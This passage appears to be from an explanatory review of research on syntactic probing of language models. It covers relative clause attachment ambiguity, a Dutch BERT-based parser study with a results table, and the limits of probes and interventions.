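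The nouns could also explain the difference. Intrinsic dimension describes a set of sentences, so more varied nouns could raise it without any ambiguity. The unambiguous versions of each sentence need a noun that doesn't suit the clause, such as "child" in a sentence about having a mortgage, so the three versions use different nouns. Measuring the dimension just before "who", before any attachment ambiguity arises, would show how much of the difference comes from the nouns.

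The study's assumption that ambiguous sentences are harder is also uncertain, since Traxler and colleagues found that people read them faster. Baroni and colleagues report that average surprisal was significantly higher for the ambiguous sentences than for the low-attachment ones in all six models. In Pythia, however, the averages were 5.39 and 5.37 nats per word piece, each with a standard error of 0.02, so the difference could easily be chance.

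When the researchers removed one layer at a time, the models' predictions changed about equally often for ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, so the difference in representation had no visible effect on behaviour. But this test used the most likely next word after the whole sentence, which should hardly depend on who paid the mortgage. And since the high and low versions have nearly the same dimension, the measure can't show which reading a model prefers, even if it detects ambiguity.

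### A Dutch parser with its own bias

A parser built on top of a language model works much like a probe, and it can add its own bias toward one reading. *Structural Ambiguity and its Disambiguation in Language Model Based Parsers* (Wijnholds and Moortgat, 2023) used Dutch phrases such as "de dokter die de patiënt geneest", which can mean "the doctor who cures the patient" or "the doctor whom the patient cures". The clause attaches to "the doctor" in both readings, which differ only in who cures whom.

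Wijnholds and Moortgat trained two parsers on top of a Dutch BERT model, using text that contained 306 clauses with subject readings and 32 with object readings. When either noun could plausibly be the subject, both parsers nearly always chose the subject reading. The researchers then put a sentence such as "The patient cures the doctor" before the ambiguous phrase, which should show which reading is intended. The language model processed both the sentence and the phrase, but the parser analysed only the phrase.

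Context made little difference. The table gives the percentage of correct readings for pairs in which either noun could easily be the subject, averaged over the two orders of the nouns. "Further training" means training the parser, but not the language model, on 2,640 examples with context.

| Parser | Correct reading | With context | With context, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-net parser | subject | 98.0 | 53.4 |
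| Proof-net parser | object | 3.5 | 55.5 |
| Dependency parser | subject | 94.5 | 66.2 |
| Dependency parser | object | 0.5 | 16.0 |

Further training removed the bias towards one reading in the proof-net parser, which combines a neural network with a logical grammar. But the parser had learned little about how to use the first sentence. It was right only about 54% of the time overall, and a parser that ignored the first sentence and always chose the same reading would score 50%. Its accuracy in labelling words in ordinary text also fell from 93% to 73%.

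The parsers' original output almost always gave the subject reading, but the imbalance in their training text could explain most of that, so the output may not reflect the language model's own reading. The results also don't show whether the language model failed to carry the information over from the first sentence or the parsers failed to find it.

### How far to trust a syntactic probe

Of the 147 probing studies that *The Grammar of Transformers* assessed, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though studies that failed to do so may be less likely to be published. Only 19% of all the studies in the review used interventions.

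*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* adds two reasons for caution. The researchers took some difficult pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and checked whether a probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model chose the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets of pairs, the two results agreed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. The researchers also trained a control probe on word meanings instead of syntax, and its performance on a model predicted that model's accuracy on irregular word forms. A correlation between one probe and one grammar test may therefore have nothing to do with syntax.

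The bias towards nearby words that Diego-Simón and colleagues found can be strong. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", a single prepositional phrase led their probe to produce more wrong parses than right ones. The wrong parses often linked the verb to the cat as well as the mouse. The probe did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, as in "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced". The researchers suggest the training text may be the cause, because most linked words in it are neighbours, and they propose training on controlled sentences with longer links. Even so, their probes recovered syntax much better than simple baselines did.

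Interventions on newer models are somewhat encouraging. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether edits to the representations of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, follow sentence structure or just word order. Most results fit sentence structure, though a few fell between the two.

Researchers don't yet seem to have tried such edits on relative clause attachment. To test this, they could train a probe on clauses that attach to the near and far nouns equally often, then use it to push a model towards attaching the clause to the far noun. After "the nephew of the teachers that", "was" should become more likely and "were" less likely. After "the nephew of the teacher that", the same edit should barely change the probability of either verb, because "was" fits both nouns. If the probability of "was" shifted there too, the edit would have changed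 something other than attachment.
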